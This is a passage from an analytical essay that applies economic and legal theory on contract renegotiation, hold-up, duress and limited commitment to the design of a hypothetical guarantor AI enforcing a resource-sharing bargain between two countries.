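This assumes that the AI measures losses against the penalty now due. If it compared a pardon with the ordinary shares instead, even the transfer to South would fail, because a pardon would leave South with its usual 50. The original terms should therefore state that a principal's entitlement includes any compensation it is owed.

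As in the Cournot case, this kind of penalty may also fail to deter a party with a small share, because it has little to lose. If the terms gave North 95 units and South 5, the AI could take at most 5 units a year from South, which might not outweigh what South could gain by cheating. The AI could take more over several years, but that would deter South only if it cared enough about those years.

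### Fines and settlements

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) extends Farrell and Maskin's model by letting the two players pay each other in every round. If both are patient and have enough money to make the payments, an equilibrium that passes the strong test always exists, and every such equilibrium is nearly efficient.

The players cannot rely on ever larger fines, because nobody can make an offender pay. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Evans construct, an offender pays one fine during a single bad round. From then until the other player offends, the offender receives barely more than the minimum it could secure alone. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that a punished player may find this so unfair that it refuses to go along, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They reply that it is not clear this is unfair, since the player broke an agreement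 it had entered voluntarily. A guarantor AI that hands out the units could avoid this problem by deducting a fine from North's share instead of reducing the share indefinitely.

Baliga and Evans prove that when fines are available and the players are patient enough, every efficient division that gives each player more than it could secure alone can pass the strong test. So renegotiation-proofness can show North and South how to protect a division, but not which one to choose.

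In Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, the players negotiate at the start of each round. If they disagree, they follow a set course that may hurt both of them until they can negotiate again. Miller and Watson consider this realistic, since workers go on strike and firms lock them out. If the players agree, they choose whatever gives them the most in total and divide the gain over the disagreement course according to fixed bargaining weights. They therefore never carry out a harsh penalty, but it determines how much the offender must pay to avoid it.

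Canceling the penalty that withholds North's share creates a surplus of 50 units. If the countries split this evenly, North ends up with 25 and South with 75, so North loses 25 units for a breach that gained it 20. If North is stronger and takes 70 percent of the surplus, it ends up with 35 and South with 65, so North loses only 15 units and gains by cheating. Stopping production would fail as a penalty even if the countries were equally strong, because an even split of the 100 units would return each to its original 50.

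This kind of settlement requires that South be able to refuse a free pardon. A guarantor AI that relied only on its own calculations would approve the pardon, since it leaves South no worse off. If the AI also required South's consent, South could demand something in return. The same veto that invites holdouts over the better method of production can therefore help deter breaches, though this effect weakens as North grows stronger.

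Renegotiation can even make incentives stronger. *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement* (Kostadinov, 2021) studies a relationship in which one party works for another and both can see conduct that a contract cannot regulate directly. The parties sign a long-term contract that would punish misconduct, then replace it once they have seen good conduct. In other settings, economists have found that the prospect of renegotiation weakens a contract's incentives.

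### A right to return to the original terms

Farrell and Maskin assume that an old agreement loses all its force once the players adopt a new one. They also describe two theories that don't make this assumption and that come closer to the position of a guarantor AI.

In Peter DeMarzo's version, the original agreement keeps its authority as a social norm, and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. A new arrangement works only if every player prefers it to the original now and at every later point. Farrell and Maskin report that this allows patient players to sustain any division that wastes nothing and gives each of them more than they could secure alone. In the published paper, *Coalitions, leadership, and social norms* (1992), DeMarzo gives this role to a leader who can only make suggestions, and shows how much those suggestions can achieve. A guarantor AI would be a leader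 that could also enforce its suggestions.

Geir Asheim's version shows why the players might refuse to cancel a penalty that hurts them both. Suppose player 1 has cheated, and player 2 offers to cancel the penalty. Player 2 could then cheat while player 1 cooperates, hurting player 1 more than the penalty would have, and afterward insist on the original rules. Under those rules, player 2 would go unpunished, because neither player carried out the penalty as prescribed. Player 1 therefore has no reason to trust the offer, and the penalty stands.

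A guarantor AI could adopt the same principle by letting any principal revoke an amendment at any time. But this would not preserve the shutdown penalty. Asheim's argument works because a pardoned player is exposed to the other player's next move. If the AI runs production itself, North is not exposed in this way, and both countries would prefer production to a shutdown on every day of the year.

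Letting principals revoke amendments would also prevent some useful deals. Suppose North lends South 10 units this year in return for 12 next year. Both countries gain from the loan when they make it, but when repayment is due, South could revoke the amendment and keep its original 50 units. North would foresee this and refuse to lend. Neither country would revoke the switch to the better method of production, since it gives each of them 60 units every year instead of 50.

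*Reneging and Renegotiation* studies a further variant, in which players are likely to distrust the later promises of someone who has cheated. This distrust makes much more cooperation possible in some games, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes that players could otherwise reach. If distrust makes a victim slower to forgive, a guarantor AI might weaken this effect, because South would no longer need to trust North's promises if the AI enforced them.

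### Proposals that cost the proposer

These theories mostly assume that players will move to an outcome they both prefer. But somebody has to propose it, and the others may respond badly. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) describes two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who get 0.5 each from an uncooperative relationship. Ann could propose a more cooperative one that would give each of them 1. But if the prevailing norm gives Bob 2 and Ann 0 when he refuses, Bob will refuse, so Ann will keep quiet. Both can be stuck at 0.5, even though they communicate freely and would honor any agreement they made.

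Safronov and Strulovici find that money can make this worse. Suppose Ann and Bob's interests coincide completely. Without payments, Bob gains nothing by refusing when Ann proposes the outcome that is best for both, so they reach it. If they can pay each other, a norm can fine whoever makes a proposal and give the money to whoever rejects it, so Bob can gain by refusing. Their earlier draft, *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (2017), shows that when players are patient and have frequent chances to make proposals, an arrangement can last if it gives each player more than that player would get under the other's favorite outcome. North's favorite outcome would leave South with little more than South's outside option, and South's favorite would do the same to North. So if both outside options are poor, even a wasteful division such as (30, 30) could last.

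Safronov and Strulovici's work suggests that an AI could also protect penalties that hurt everyone by punishing anyone who asks for a waiver and rewarding anyone who refuses one. But if it treated all proposals like this, nobody would suggest the better method of production. Under the no-loss rule, a rejected proposal leaves the original terms in force, so North risks nothing by proposing (60, 60), and South gets only its existing 50 units if it refuses.

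Safronov and Strulovici also describe a trade-off in how hard it should be to amend an agreement. A constitution that excludes all amendments is perfectly stable, aside from revolutions, but it preserves its mistakes. If a simple majority can amend it, there may be no stable arrangement. Requiring more votes allows more arrangements to last, including more bad ones.

The principals might also propose to change the amendment rule itself, then the rule for changing that rule, and so on. Safronov and Strulovici prove that no set of proposals can include a rule for handling every proposal in the set. They avoid the problem by judging each proposal only by the payoffs it would lead to. An AI applying the no-loss rule can do the same by checking whether changing the amendment rule would make any principal lose.

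### Three or more principals

Farrell and Maskin study only two players. They say their results extend easily to larger groups, but they doubt that their definitions are right for them. With three players, two can make a deal that leaves out the third, and neither the weak nor the strong test accounts for such deals.

Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, show how groups can discourage such deals. Only two of Ann, Bella and Carol can share a room, and anyone left alone gets 1. Ann gets 3 from rooming with Bella and 2 from rooming with Carol. Bella gets 3 with Carol and 2 with Ann, and Carol gets 3 with Ann and 2 with Bella. Whoever rooms together, one of them and the person left out would both gain by pairing up instead. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other.

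No arrangement is stable in a single round, but one is if they choose again every month. Ann and Bella share, and if Bella leaves for Carol, then Ann and Carol share from the next month on and Bella is alone. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 afterward, which is no better than a steady 2 as long as her discount factor is at least 1/2. Carol would gain from this, but she can't pair up with Bella unless Bella agrees, so punishing Bella is enough to prevent the deal.

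Ali and Liu find that such threats generally work unless the members of a coalition have closely aligned interests. The threats still work when members pay each other, as long as everyone can see the payments, because the others can adjust the punishment according to who paid whom. Secret payments can align a coalition's interests completely, which makes the coalition hard to punish. Ali and Liu assume that a group can agree to break with a plan but cannot renegotiate what everyone expects to happen afterward, so their result adds to the theory of renegotiation without replacing it.

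The no-loss rule would stop two principals from amending the original terms at the expense of a third, but they could still cooperate outside the bargain, for example by secretly paying each other to break it. Ali and Liu's results suggest that a guarantor AI for several principals should be able to see the payments between them. Openness also helps in the arrangements that Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) study in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, where many partners punish a player who cheats one of them. When everyone can see what everyone else does, the possibility of renegotiation doesn't weaken these arrangements.

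### When power shifts

Farrell and Maskin's two players face the same game in every round, with the same options and payoffs whatever they did before, so neither ever grows stronger. Goldlücke and Kranz (2022) study relationships in which decisions have lasting effects. In such a relationship, a party may hold back from a useful investment because it would weaken its position in later negotiations. Economists usually study the Pareto optimal equilibria of these relationships, but Goldlücke and Kranz argue that these equilibria, even when they are renegotiation-proof, don't account for this plausible worry. They propose an approach in which the parties negotiate repeatedly and their current positions affect the result. South might have the same worry about an amendment that raised its income but made it depend on North's factories.

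*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining (2025)* examines bargaining in which the status quo can change over time. If it changes for reasons outside the players' control, they never commit to moderate demands in equilibria where behavior depends only on the current situation, and some of the possible gains are lost. If the status quo instead responds to what the players do, there are equilibria in which they almost always commit to moderate demands and lose almost none of the possible gains. These equilibria also satisfy the paper's own version of renegotiation-proofness, which is neither stricter nor looser than Farrell and Maskin's.

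North's growth raises a more basic problem for the original terms. Theorem 1 and Baliga and Evans's result both require each player to get more than it could secure alone. With a breakdown outcome of (70, 10), only divisions that give North between 70 and 90 of the 100 units meet this condition. No system of penance or fines between the two countries could hold North to 50 units, so only the AI's own strength could uphold (50, 50).

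## The case for refusing every amendment

An AI strong enough to hold North to 50 units could also refuse changes that both countries want, and on the strictest view of its job, it should. One reason is that principals can't use mutual punishments as threats if they can waive them. The argument also applies when nobody has cheated, because people who know they can change a deal later behave differently beforehand, and they can lose more from that than they gain from the change.

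### Extra wages at sea

Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries. In *Harris v Watson* (1791) and *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), English sailors sued for extra wages that their captains had promised them mid-voyage, and lost. In the first case, Lord Kenyon reasoned that if sailors could insist on such promises, they would "in many cases suffer a ship to sink" unless the captain met their demands. In the second, Lord Ellenborough agreed with that result but doubted the reason. He held that the promise had no force because the sailors already owed the captain their work and so had given nothing in return for it.

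Still, a captain in a storm would rather pay extra than drown, and the sailors would rather have the money. *The Law of Contract Modifications* (Aivazian, Trebilcock and Penny, 1984) describes the paradox. People rarely agree to pay more for the same thing unless the other side has gained some hold over them since they signed, which suggests that courts should refuse to enforce modifications. But they also rarely agree to a modification unless they expect to be better off with it than without it, which suggests that courts should enforce modifications.

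Aivazian and colleagues trace the conflict to two kinds of efficiency. A change is statically efficient if it leaves the parties better off given their current situation. A rule about changes is dynamically efficient if it gives people good incentives over the whole life of a deal, starting before they sign it. Paying the sailors more during the storm is statically efficient, but enforcing such promises is dynamically inefficient because it gives every crew a reason to wait for bad weather and then demand more pay.

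Refusing every amendment makes it pointless to demand better terms by threatening to quit. In *Alaska Packers v Domenico* (1902), sailors who had reached Alaska refused to work until their employer's representative signed for higher pay, and the place was too remote for him to find replacements. The court held the new agreement void. If sailors know in advance that a court will do this, they can only do the job or abandon it, and doing it nearly always pays better.

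Aivazian and colleagues conclude that none of this would matter in a perfect market. If everyone foresaw the extortion and negotiating cost nothing, employers would offer lower wages at the start, and sailors would earn the same overall under either rule. In practice, people waste time haggling and spend money on precautions. Employers also can't tell which sailors will extort more later, so honest sailors get the reduced wage too, never make up the difference, and leave the trade.

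### Hold-up

The sailors' tactic is a form of hold-up, in which one party waits until the other has committed itself and then asks for better terms. An AI that measured losses against the original terms would turn the sailors down, because the captain would be paying more for the same work. But the no-loss rule would allow another form of hold-up.

Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, describe a seller who can spend 12 units on fitting a product to one buyer's needs. With the investment, the product has an 80 percent chance of being worth 40 to the buyer and a 20 percent chance of being worth 20. Without it, the product will certainly be worth 20. Both parties can see the product's eventual value but couldn't prove it in court, and the buyer can't see whether the seller invested. So they can't simply write a contract that pays for the investment.

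They can write a cleverer contract, in which the seller pays the buyer 12 units at signing. Once both know the product's value, the seller names a price, and the buyer must take it or walk away. The seller asks for the full value, which averages 36, so it expects to keep 12 after the investment and the initial payment. The buyer keeps the initial 12, so they share the expected gain of 24 equally.

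Now let the buyer reopen the deal. If the product is worth 40, the buyer rejects the price, returns the 12 units and proposes a fresh negotiation. The seller has already spent the money on the investment, and both get nothing if they don't trade, so equally strong bargainers settle on a price of 20. The buyer gains 20 instead of 12. Expecting this, the seller compares its options:

| What the seller does | What it can expect |
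|---|---|
| Signs and invests | 5.6 |
| Signs but doesn't invest | 8 |
| Doesn't sign, and later sells the ordinary product for half its value | 10 |

The seller doesn't sign or invest, and the two of them share 20 instead of 24.

An AI following the no-loss rule would allow this. Once the buyer has rejected the offer, the contract gives neither party anything from the sale, so a new deal at 20 makes both better off. An AI that refused every amendment would make the first offer final, so the buyer would gain nothing by rejecting it.

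### Insurance after the work

The problem can also arise without exploitation. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* (1990) distinguishes contracts from repeated games, where the parties want to renegotiate punishments. A contract may instead balance sharing risks against using resources well, and the parties may want to abandon it once they know how the risk turned out.

*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) models an employer that pays for results because it can't see how hard an employee works. The employer and employee can renegotiate after the work is done but before anyone knows the result.

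Suppose North pays South to maintain some machinery, separately from the yearly division of 100 units. The machinery has an 80 percent chance of lasting five years if South is careful and a 40 percent chance if South is careless. Neither North nor the AI can see how careful South was. North is indifferent to risk, but in this example South is averse to it, and South's utility from a payment is the square root of that payment. Being careful lowers South's utility by 2 points. South won't take the job for less than 6 points, the utility it would get from a sure payment of 36 units for careless work.

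The cheapest terms that make care worthwhile pay South 81 units if the machinery lasts and 16 if it doesn't. The table compares these terms with a sure payment that the countries might agree on once the work is finished.

| What North pays | South's utility if careful | South's utility if careless | North's average cost if South is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 or 16, depending on the result | 6 | 6 | 68 |
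| 64 whatever happens | 6 | 8 | 64 |

Under the risky terms, South does equally well whether or not it is careful, and a slightly larger bonus from North would make care the better choice. Once South has been careful, the gamble costs North 68 units on average, but South values it the same as a sure 64. Both gain if they replace it with a sure payment of 66. The risk was there to motivate South, and the maintenance is already done. Neither side does worse than under the original terms, so the no-loss rule allows the change.

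South can foresee this. If it will get a sure payment anyway, being careful loses it 2 points and gains it nothing, so it is careless. North expects that carelessness and won't offer 64 units for work it could have bought for 36. Fudenberg and Tirole prove that when the parties can renegotiate in this way, the employer can never be certain of getting high effort.

North can get care only some of the time. Suppose the terms let South choose, after the work, between a sure 36 units and the gamble. A careful South prefers the gamble, and a careless one is content with the 36. North might still want to make the gamble safer, but then a careless South would prefer it too, unless North also raised the sure payment. With these numbers, each small step toward more insurance saves North 1 unit if South was careful and costs it 3 if South was careless. North therefore leaves the terms alone only if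 the chance that South was careful is at most 75 percent. The working-paper version, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), gives the general formula for this ceiling. South need not choose at random, because small private differences in how burdensome careful work is would have the same effect.

If lasting machinery is worth 200 units to North, North keeps an average of 92 units after paying South when the terms are binding, and 80 when they can be renegotiated. South's utility is 6 in both cases. So the freedom to make a change that would benefit both countries leaves North 12 units worse off on average and South no better off.

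This result depends on who proposes the change. Wickelgren (2003) notes in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* that Ma and Matthews found that the best original contract survives renegotiation when the worker makes the offer. An AI might therefore limit the damage by controlling who can propose which changes. If it could inspect the maintenance, it might also remove the cause by paying South for being careful, so that South would not have to bear any risk.

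### Clauses that forbid changes

Parties who can benefit from a deal they can't change might write a ban on changes into it. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that a contract can bind the parties not only to each other but also to the original terms, even if both later want different ones, and she suggests ways the law could make this easier. Schwartz and Scott go further and say that courts should enforce a ban on modifications. In their example, the court would order the buyer to pay the other 20 units.

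Courts in England and America do not accept such bans. "Those who make a contract may unmake it," the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919, and he applied this to every clause, including one that forbids changes. Schwartz and Scott think the courts assume that people change a deal only for good reason, and so can have no good reason to stop themselves from changing it. The examples of the seller and the maintenance contract show where this reasoning goes wrong.

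Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, doubts that many people want clauses that ban amendments, though he accepts that they could be useful. A software developer might quote a low price for a website that a retailer needs by October, then threaten in August to stop work unless the retailer pays more. If the contract could not change, the developer would have no reason to bluff or to quote a price it didn't mean to keep. But Davis found no reported case in which anyone had asked an English or American court to enforce a pure ban in a two-party contract.

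He also argues that parties could already get the same effect by promising that any gain from a modification will go to a trust with too many beneficiaries to buy off. He sees no sign that anyone does this, and takes that as evidence that few people would gain much from an unchangeable contract.

That evidence counts against the strict view, but it comes from commercial life, where people have other protections. Businesses want to keep their customers, and courts often refuse to enforce a modification that one side extorted. North and South have only one bargain of this kind and no court above them. Where many parties have a stake in a deal, they sometimes restrict changes. Davis reports that the National Hockey League's collective agreement appeared to prohibit any renegotiation of players' contracts.

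A guarantor AI could also enforce a ban on amendments more easily than a court. A court hears about a modification only if somebody sues, and parties who are happy with a change won't. Even a party who regrets the change may be afraid to sue someone whose help they still need. The parties can also disguise a modification as a separate transaction. The AI carries out the terms itself, so a change has no effect until the AI accepts it.

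An outsider who enforces a ban might take a bribe to look the other way. Davis mentions the economist Thomas Schelling's solution of choosing an enforcer who needs to keep a reputation for never renegotiating. A guarantor AI wouldn't need that reputation if its builders had made it faithful to the terms and given it no use for a share of the gains.

An AI that refused every amendment would still have trouble with private deals. North could promise South 64 units from its own treasury in exchange for whatever the AI pays for the maintenance. The AI would pay 81 or 16 exactly as the terms require, and South would have its insurance anyway. To prevent this, the AI would have to watch and restrict what the two countries do with their own money, a much larger power than declining to amend a contract.

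### What a ban costs

Aivazian and colleagues point out that people who could write terms for every contingency, and enforce them for free, would never need to modify them. A ban on amendments would therefore do them no harm. Real drafters can't write such complete terms, and may not even be able to describe the exceptions they want. Davis gives the example of a bonus that depends on visits to a retailer's website. The parties might want to drop it in an unusually severe downturn, but find it hard to define one in advance.

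Small oversights in a bargain can be very expensive if a machine carries out the terms exactly. Aivazian and colleagues imagine a contractor who agrees to dig a cellar for $2,000. The cellar is worth $3,000 to the homeowner, but the ground turns out to be so bad that digging it would cost $30,000. Both would be much better off if the contractor paid the homeowner $10,000 to call off the job, but an AI that refused every amendment would have the cellar dug anyway.

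A ban can also favor whoever had the upper hand at signing. *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* (Schmitz 2005) models an employer who hires a worker with no savings for two successive tasks. Suppose a success is worth 10 to the employer, and the worker succeeds 80 percent of the time with an effort that costs 1, and 40 percent of the time without it. The employer can't fine someone who has nothing, so to motivate the effort it has to offer a bonus of 2.5 for each success. After the cost of the effort, the worker gains an average of 1 per task.

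The employer can save money by announcing that a worker who fails the first task will get no bonus for the second. The worker then has more to lose by failing, so a first bonus of 1.5 is enough to motivate effort on the first task. But after a failure, the worker makes no effort on the second task, and both would prefer to bring the bonus back. If they can, the threat has no effect and the employer might as well offer both bonuses from the start. The employer then expects 12 and the worker 2. If the law lets the employer rule out changes, the employer expects 12.4 and the worker 1, so the total falls from 14 to 13.4.

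Schmitz also finds cases where the ban helps both sides, because without it the employer would drop the worker and do something else. He concludes that there is no general answer to whether renegotiation is good or bad. North and South signed as equals, so neither could have forced an inflexible deal on the other. But a state that joined a bargain from a weak position might have reason to fear a clause against amendments.

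*Designing Contract Modification*, a law article, adds that changes are normal in long-term commercial contracts, and that the prospect of them can get people to sign earlier. A party that expects its bargaining power to improve may otherwise wait. If North had expected to grow, it might not have agreed to a permanent (50, 50).

### Which gains are safe to admit

Aivazian and colleagues conclude that enforcing all modifications and refusing them all are both inefficient. They would refuse any modification that results only from one party's new power over the other. When circumstances really have changed, they look at which party was supposed to bear the risk.

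Aivazian and colleagues disagree with the legal scholar Richard Posner, who would generally enforce changes of that second kind. In *Goebel v Linn* (1882), an ice company ran short after a mild winter and refused to supply a brewery at the agreed price. The brewery had a lot of beer to keep cold and agreed to pay more. The court enforced the new price, and Posner approved. Aivazian and colleagues are more cautious, because mild winters are an ordinary hazard of selling ice. The company could have arranged other supplies or charged more from the beginning. If it can pass the loss to its customers whenever the weather is warm, it has less reason to do either. They would support the decision only if the winter was very unusual.

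By the same reasoning, they would not let a large builder charge extra for difficult soil, because a firm that digs many foundations can spread the cost across all of them. But they approve of a rent reduction in a wartime London case. The tenant of an apartment block had signed a 99-year lease in 1937, and the landlord reduced the rent in 1940 because the war had made many of the apartments impossible to let. Neither side could have done much about the war, and the chance of one was presumably too small to affect how carefully either behaved. The reduction saved them both from a loss without encouraging future tenants to be careless.

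A change is also safe if whoever wants it pays its full cost. A homeowner who decides on larger windows halfway through a renovation and pays the builder for the extra work hasn't shifted any risk to the builder.

This suggests that a guarantor AI should add a test to the no-loss rule and ask whether any principal would have taken less care, or invested less, if it had known that the AI would allow the change. The better method of production passes because nobody's earlier efforts depended on the total staying at 100 units, and the prospect of using such a method would have made the countries look harder for one if they had been looking. South's insurance fails, and so does a waiver of any other risk that the terms assigned to a principal to influence its conduct. North and South could still safely agree on a sure payment for maintenance that hasn't started, since that wouldn't change the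 reward for work already done.

The test is harder to apply than a comparison of payoffs, because the AI has to judge what people expected years ago. Anyone who wants relief will say that the event was unforeseeable, and Aivazian and colleagues admit that parties may try to exploit exceptions like theirs. The event must also have been more than unlikely, since most insurance covers unlikely events. The drafters could reduce the guesswork by listing in the original terms the risks and rewards that no later agreement may change. They would need to say only which incentives they were relying on, without predicting what improvements might turn up.

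## The case for letting the terms follow power

A guarantor AI that refuses transfers, or refuses every amendment, must be able to hold North to the existing terms. Suppose it can't. North asks for a larger share, the AI refuses, and North breaks the bargain, which leaves North with 70 units and South with 10. If the AI had raised North's share to 70, North would have had nothing to gain by leaving, and South would have kept 30.

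A bargain like this lasts only while each party prefers it to leaving, so a transfer to the strong can save the weak from a larger loss. In models of limited commitment, where nobody can force a party to stay, economists have worked out when such a transfer is necessary and how big it has to be.

### A wage that moves only when someone would leave

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, imagine a firm and a worker who agree on wages far into the future. The spot wage, the market's current pay for the same work, varies randomly. Either side can break the agreement without penalty and trade at the spot wage instead. The firm is indifferent to risk and the worker is averse to it, so both could gain from a steady wage. But the worker would leave if the spot wage rose far enough above the steady wage, and the firm would drop the worker if it fell far enough below.

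The best contract that neither side ever wants to break has a range of wages for each level of the spot wage. The contract wage changes only when it falls outside the current range, and then only by enough to bring it back in. Suppose the range is 22 to 30 when the spot wage is high, 16 to 26 when it is average and 12 to 18 when it is low. A worker who starts at 20 when the spot wage is average gets 22 when it rises to high, still gets 22 when it returns to average, and gets 18 when it falls to low.

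Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, explain why the wage changes only when it must. Suppose the wage were due to fall next year even though the firm would stay at a higher one. The firm could pay a little less this year and a little more next year. The worker would value the steadier income, so the firm could keep part of the benefit. So in the best contract, the wage falls only when the firm would otherwise leave and rises only when the worker would.

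*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) applies similar reasoning to people who insure each other. They end up fully insured in the long run if they are patient enough; otherwise, some risk always remains. An earlier draft, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), explains that a lucky person would share because anyone who is rich today will be poor some day and will then want help.

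In the draft's example, a coin toss each round gives one of two people all 100 units available. Each person's utility is the square root of what they consume, and their discount factor is 0.5, so all future rounds together count as much as the present one. A winner who keeps everything gets 10 points of utility now and, once the arrangement has collapsed, an average of 5 in each later round, for a discounted total of 15. Equal sharing gives about 7.1 in every round, for a discounted total of about 14.1, so the winner would rather keep everything.

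An arrangement in which the winner keeps 64 units and hands over 36 does hold. It gives the winner 8 points now and an average of 7 afterward, which also adds up to 15. The loser gets less than under equal sharing, but equal sharing would hold only if the discount factor were about 0.59 or more.

### The smallest concession for North and South

These models compare whole futures, but a version that looks at one year at a time shows how the rule works. Each year the AI checks whether North and South both get at least their outside options. If they do, it leaves the shares alone. Otherwise, it moves the shares by the least amount that makes staying worthwhile. The table compares this rule with an AI that restarts the bargaining every year and applies Nash's solution. In every row, a collapse would destroy 20 of the 100 units.

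| North's position | Breakdown outcome (North, South) | Smallest concession | Bargaining restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as South | (40, 40) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Somewhat stronger | (50, 30) | (50, 50) | (60, 40) |
| Much stronger | (70, 10) | (70, 30) | (80, 20) |
| As strong as South again | (40, 40) | (60, 40) | (50, 50) |

The equal split holds until North's outside option passes 50. At 70 the terms become (70, 30), which leaves South 10 units better off than a fresh negotiation would. North gets exactly what it could take by leaving, so South keeps all 20 units that a collapse would destroy.

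In the last row North has lost its advantage, but its share only drops to 60, the most it can have without driving South out. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, contrast this with a simpler model by Coate and Ravallion, in which shares return to their original level whenever they can. An AI that followed the simpler model would go back to (50, 50). That sounds fairer to South, but a strong party will give up more today if it can keep a larger share later. Ligon and colleagues note that Dixit, Grossman and Gul's theory of political compromise works the same way. Two parties take turns controlling a fixed total, and each party's share depends on its past as well as its present support.

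The one-year version also exaggerates how much North can demand. Suppose North expects to be this strong for only a year and would get only 40 units a year afterward if the bargain collapsed. Leaving would gain it 20 units once and lose it 10 in every later year, so it will stay for 50 unless its discount factor is below two-thirds. North can force the full concession only if its advantage lasts or it is impatient.

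### Insurance in three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the theory in villages in southern India. Households in such villages often help each other through gifts and informal loans, with no written records and no court to collect the debts. Their data cover six years of income and spending on food and clothing for 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara.

They compared four accounts of how households share risk. In one, every household lives on its own income, and in another, the village insures everyone fully. The other two assume limited commitment, one with concessions that last and one with shares that return to their original level. For each household, they treated the rest of the village as a single partner. They took the household's spending in the first year as its starting share and used actual incomes to predict its spending in later years.

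The model with lasting concessions fitted best in all three villages, though in Aurepalle it barely beat the version without them. The full-insurance model fitted worse, and the model in which households live on their own income fitted much worse still. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of spending changed by about 28 percent as much in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. When fitted to changes in spending, the model with lasting concessions predicted about 12.5, 12.5 and 13 percent, which is very close in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual figure in Aurepalle.

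This version of the model predicted more inequality than the villages had, and wealthier households consumed less than it implied they could. When fitted to levels of spending instead, the model matched the distribution better but predicted almost no response to income. So households with good outside options got more, but apparently not all they could have insisted on.

The later paper *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that a model of village-wide insurance wrongly predicts a stronger response to gains than to losses, and that smaller insurance groups fit the data better. Kinnan (2011), in *Distinguishing barriers to insurance in Thai villages*, lists rival explanations for incomplete insurance, such as people hiding their income or having limited access to loans. The Indian evidence suggests that people without an enforcer can keep most of a bargain by adjusting it slightly,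 but it can't show what an enforcer should do.

### Concessions to credible threats

Contract law also deals with threats to leave. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) argue in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* that a court should enforce a concession if the threat behind it was credible, meaning that the person who made the threat would otherwise have carried it out.

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 60 for something worth 100 to it, and the seller's cost unexpectedly rises from 50 to 80. The seller is nearly bankrupt, so if it breaks the contract, the buyer will recover only 10 in damages. The seller would lose 20 by delivering and 10 by not delivering, so its threat to breach is credible. Any price between 70 and 90 would leave both of them better off than a breach. But if the seller expects a court to cancel the increase afterward, it will breach instead of asking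 for one, and the buyer will get 10 instead of, say, the 30 it would have kept at a price of 70.

Courts usually ask instead whether the threatened party had a reasonable alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar object that anyone with a good alternative would have refused the demand, so this test cancels the concessions that people most needed to make. In *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), a supplier of brake parts was losing money and threatened to close unless its customer paid 30 percent more. A month later it demanded another 30 percent. The customer agreed both times because a shortage would have disrupted its deliveries to carmakers, and the court later held that the customer had acted under duress. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think the supplier would almost certainly have closed. If suppliers in that position know courts will cancel the higher price, their customers won't get the parts at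 all.

Their test depends only on what the threatening party would gain or lose. If wrecking the shared AI would leave North with 40 units and South with 5, North's threat to wreck it wouldn't be credible, however much South feared it. But a threat can become credible if North can carry it out a little at a time. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give the example of a seller who withholds delivery one day at a time, so that each day adds only a little to what the seller owes. North could likewise delay one shipment after another, losing little each time.

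Even a credible threat doesn't entitle someone to everything they demand. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggest that a court could enforce only the smallest increase that makes the seller willing to deliver, which is 70 in the example. The buyer could also announce that it will pay that much, and the seller could then no longer credibly threaten to hold out for more. An AI that followed this advice would give North 70 units instead of 80, the same amount as under the smallest-concession rule.

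The buyer may not know whether the seller is bluffing. A court can solve this problem if it can check the seller's costs afterward, because a seller who knows the court will expose a bluff has no reason to try one. A guarantor AI might be able to check North's forces and finances before changing anything, but its mistakes could encourage bluffing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar find that if a court sometimes believes a false claim, sellers whose costs haven't risen will start asking for more too.

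This challenges the argument that refusing every amendment protects people who invest in a deal. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that if a threat is credible, refusal leads to a breach, which may hurt an investor more than a worse price would. By contrast, the Alaskan sailors who stopped work for higher pay were, by most accounts, bluffing, so the court's refusal to enforce the higher wages cost the employer nothing.

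### Spending to get a better share

If North knows that its share will follow its strength, it has a reason to build strength it doesn't otherwise need. Suppose its outside option is 50, and it could raise this to 70 by maintaining forces for 15 units a year. Under the smallest-concession rule, its share would go from 50 to 70, leaving it with 55 after paying for the forces, a net gain of 5. South's share would drop to 30, and the two countries would have 85 units between them instead of 100, because North would have spent 15 only to improve its bargaining position.

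If South could cancel North's advantage by also spending 15 before the AI moved the terms, it would have a reason to arm too. Its share would stay at 50, leaving it with 35 after the spending instead of 30. Both countries would then have an army and 35 units each, 15 fewer than if neither had armed.

The smallest-concession rule discourages modest buildups. If North raised its outside option from 40 to 50 and lowered South's by the same amount, it would gain 10 units from an AI that restarts the bargaining every year and nothing from one that makes the smallest concession. But the rule wouldn't discourage a buildup large enough to make leaving attractive. Refusing concessions wouldn't either, unless the AI could also stop North from leaving. North could arm, break the bargain, take 70 units, and still have 55 after paying for its forces. South would then have 10 units instead of the 30 it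 would keep under the smallest-concession rule.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar admit that this kind of spending weakens their case. A seller whose costs have risen, but not enough to make its threat credible, might deliberately inflate them further. It might also take on so much debt that it could never pay damages. They suggest that courts refuse to enforce a concession when the courts can see that the seller deliberately made its threat credible. It is harder to catch a seller that merely neglects to find a second supplier, and so makes a costly shortage more likely.

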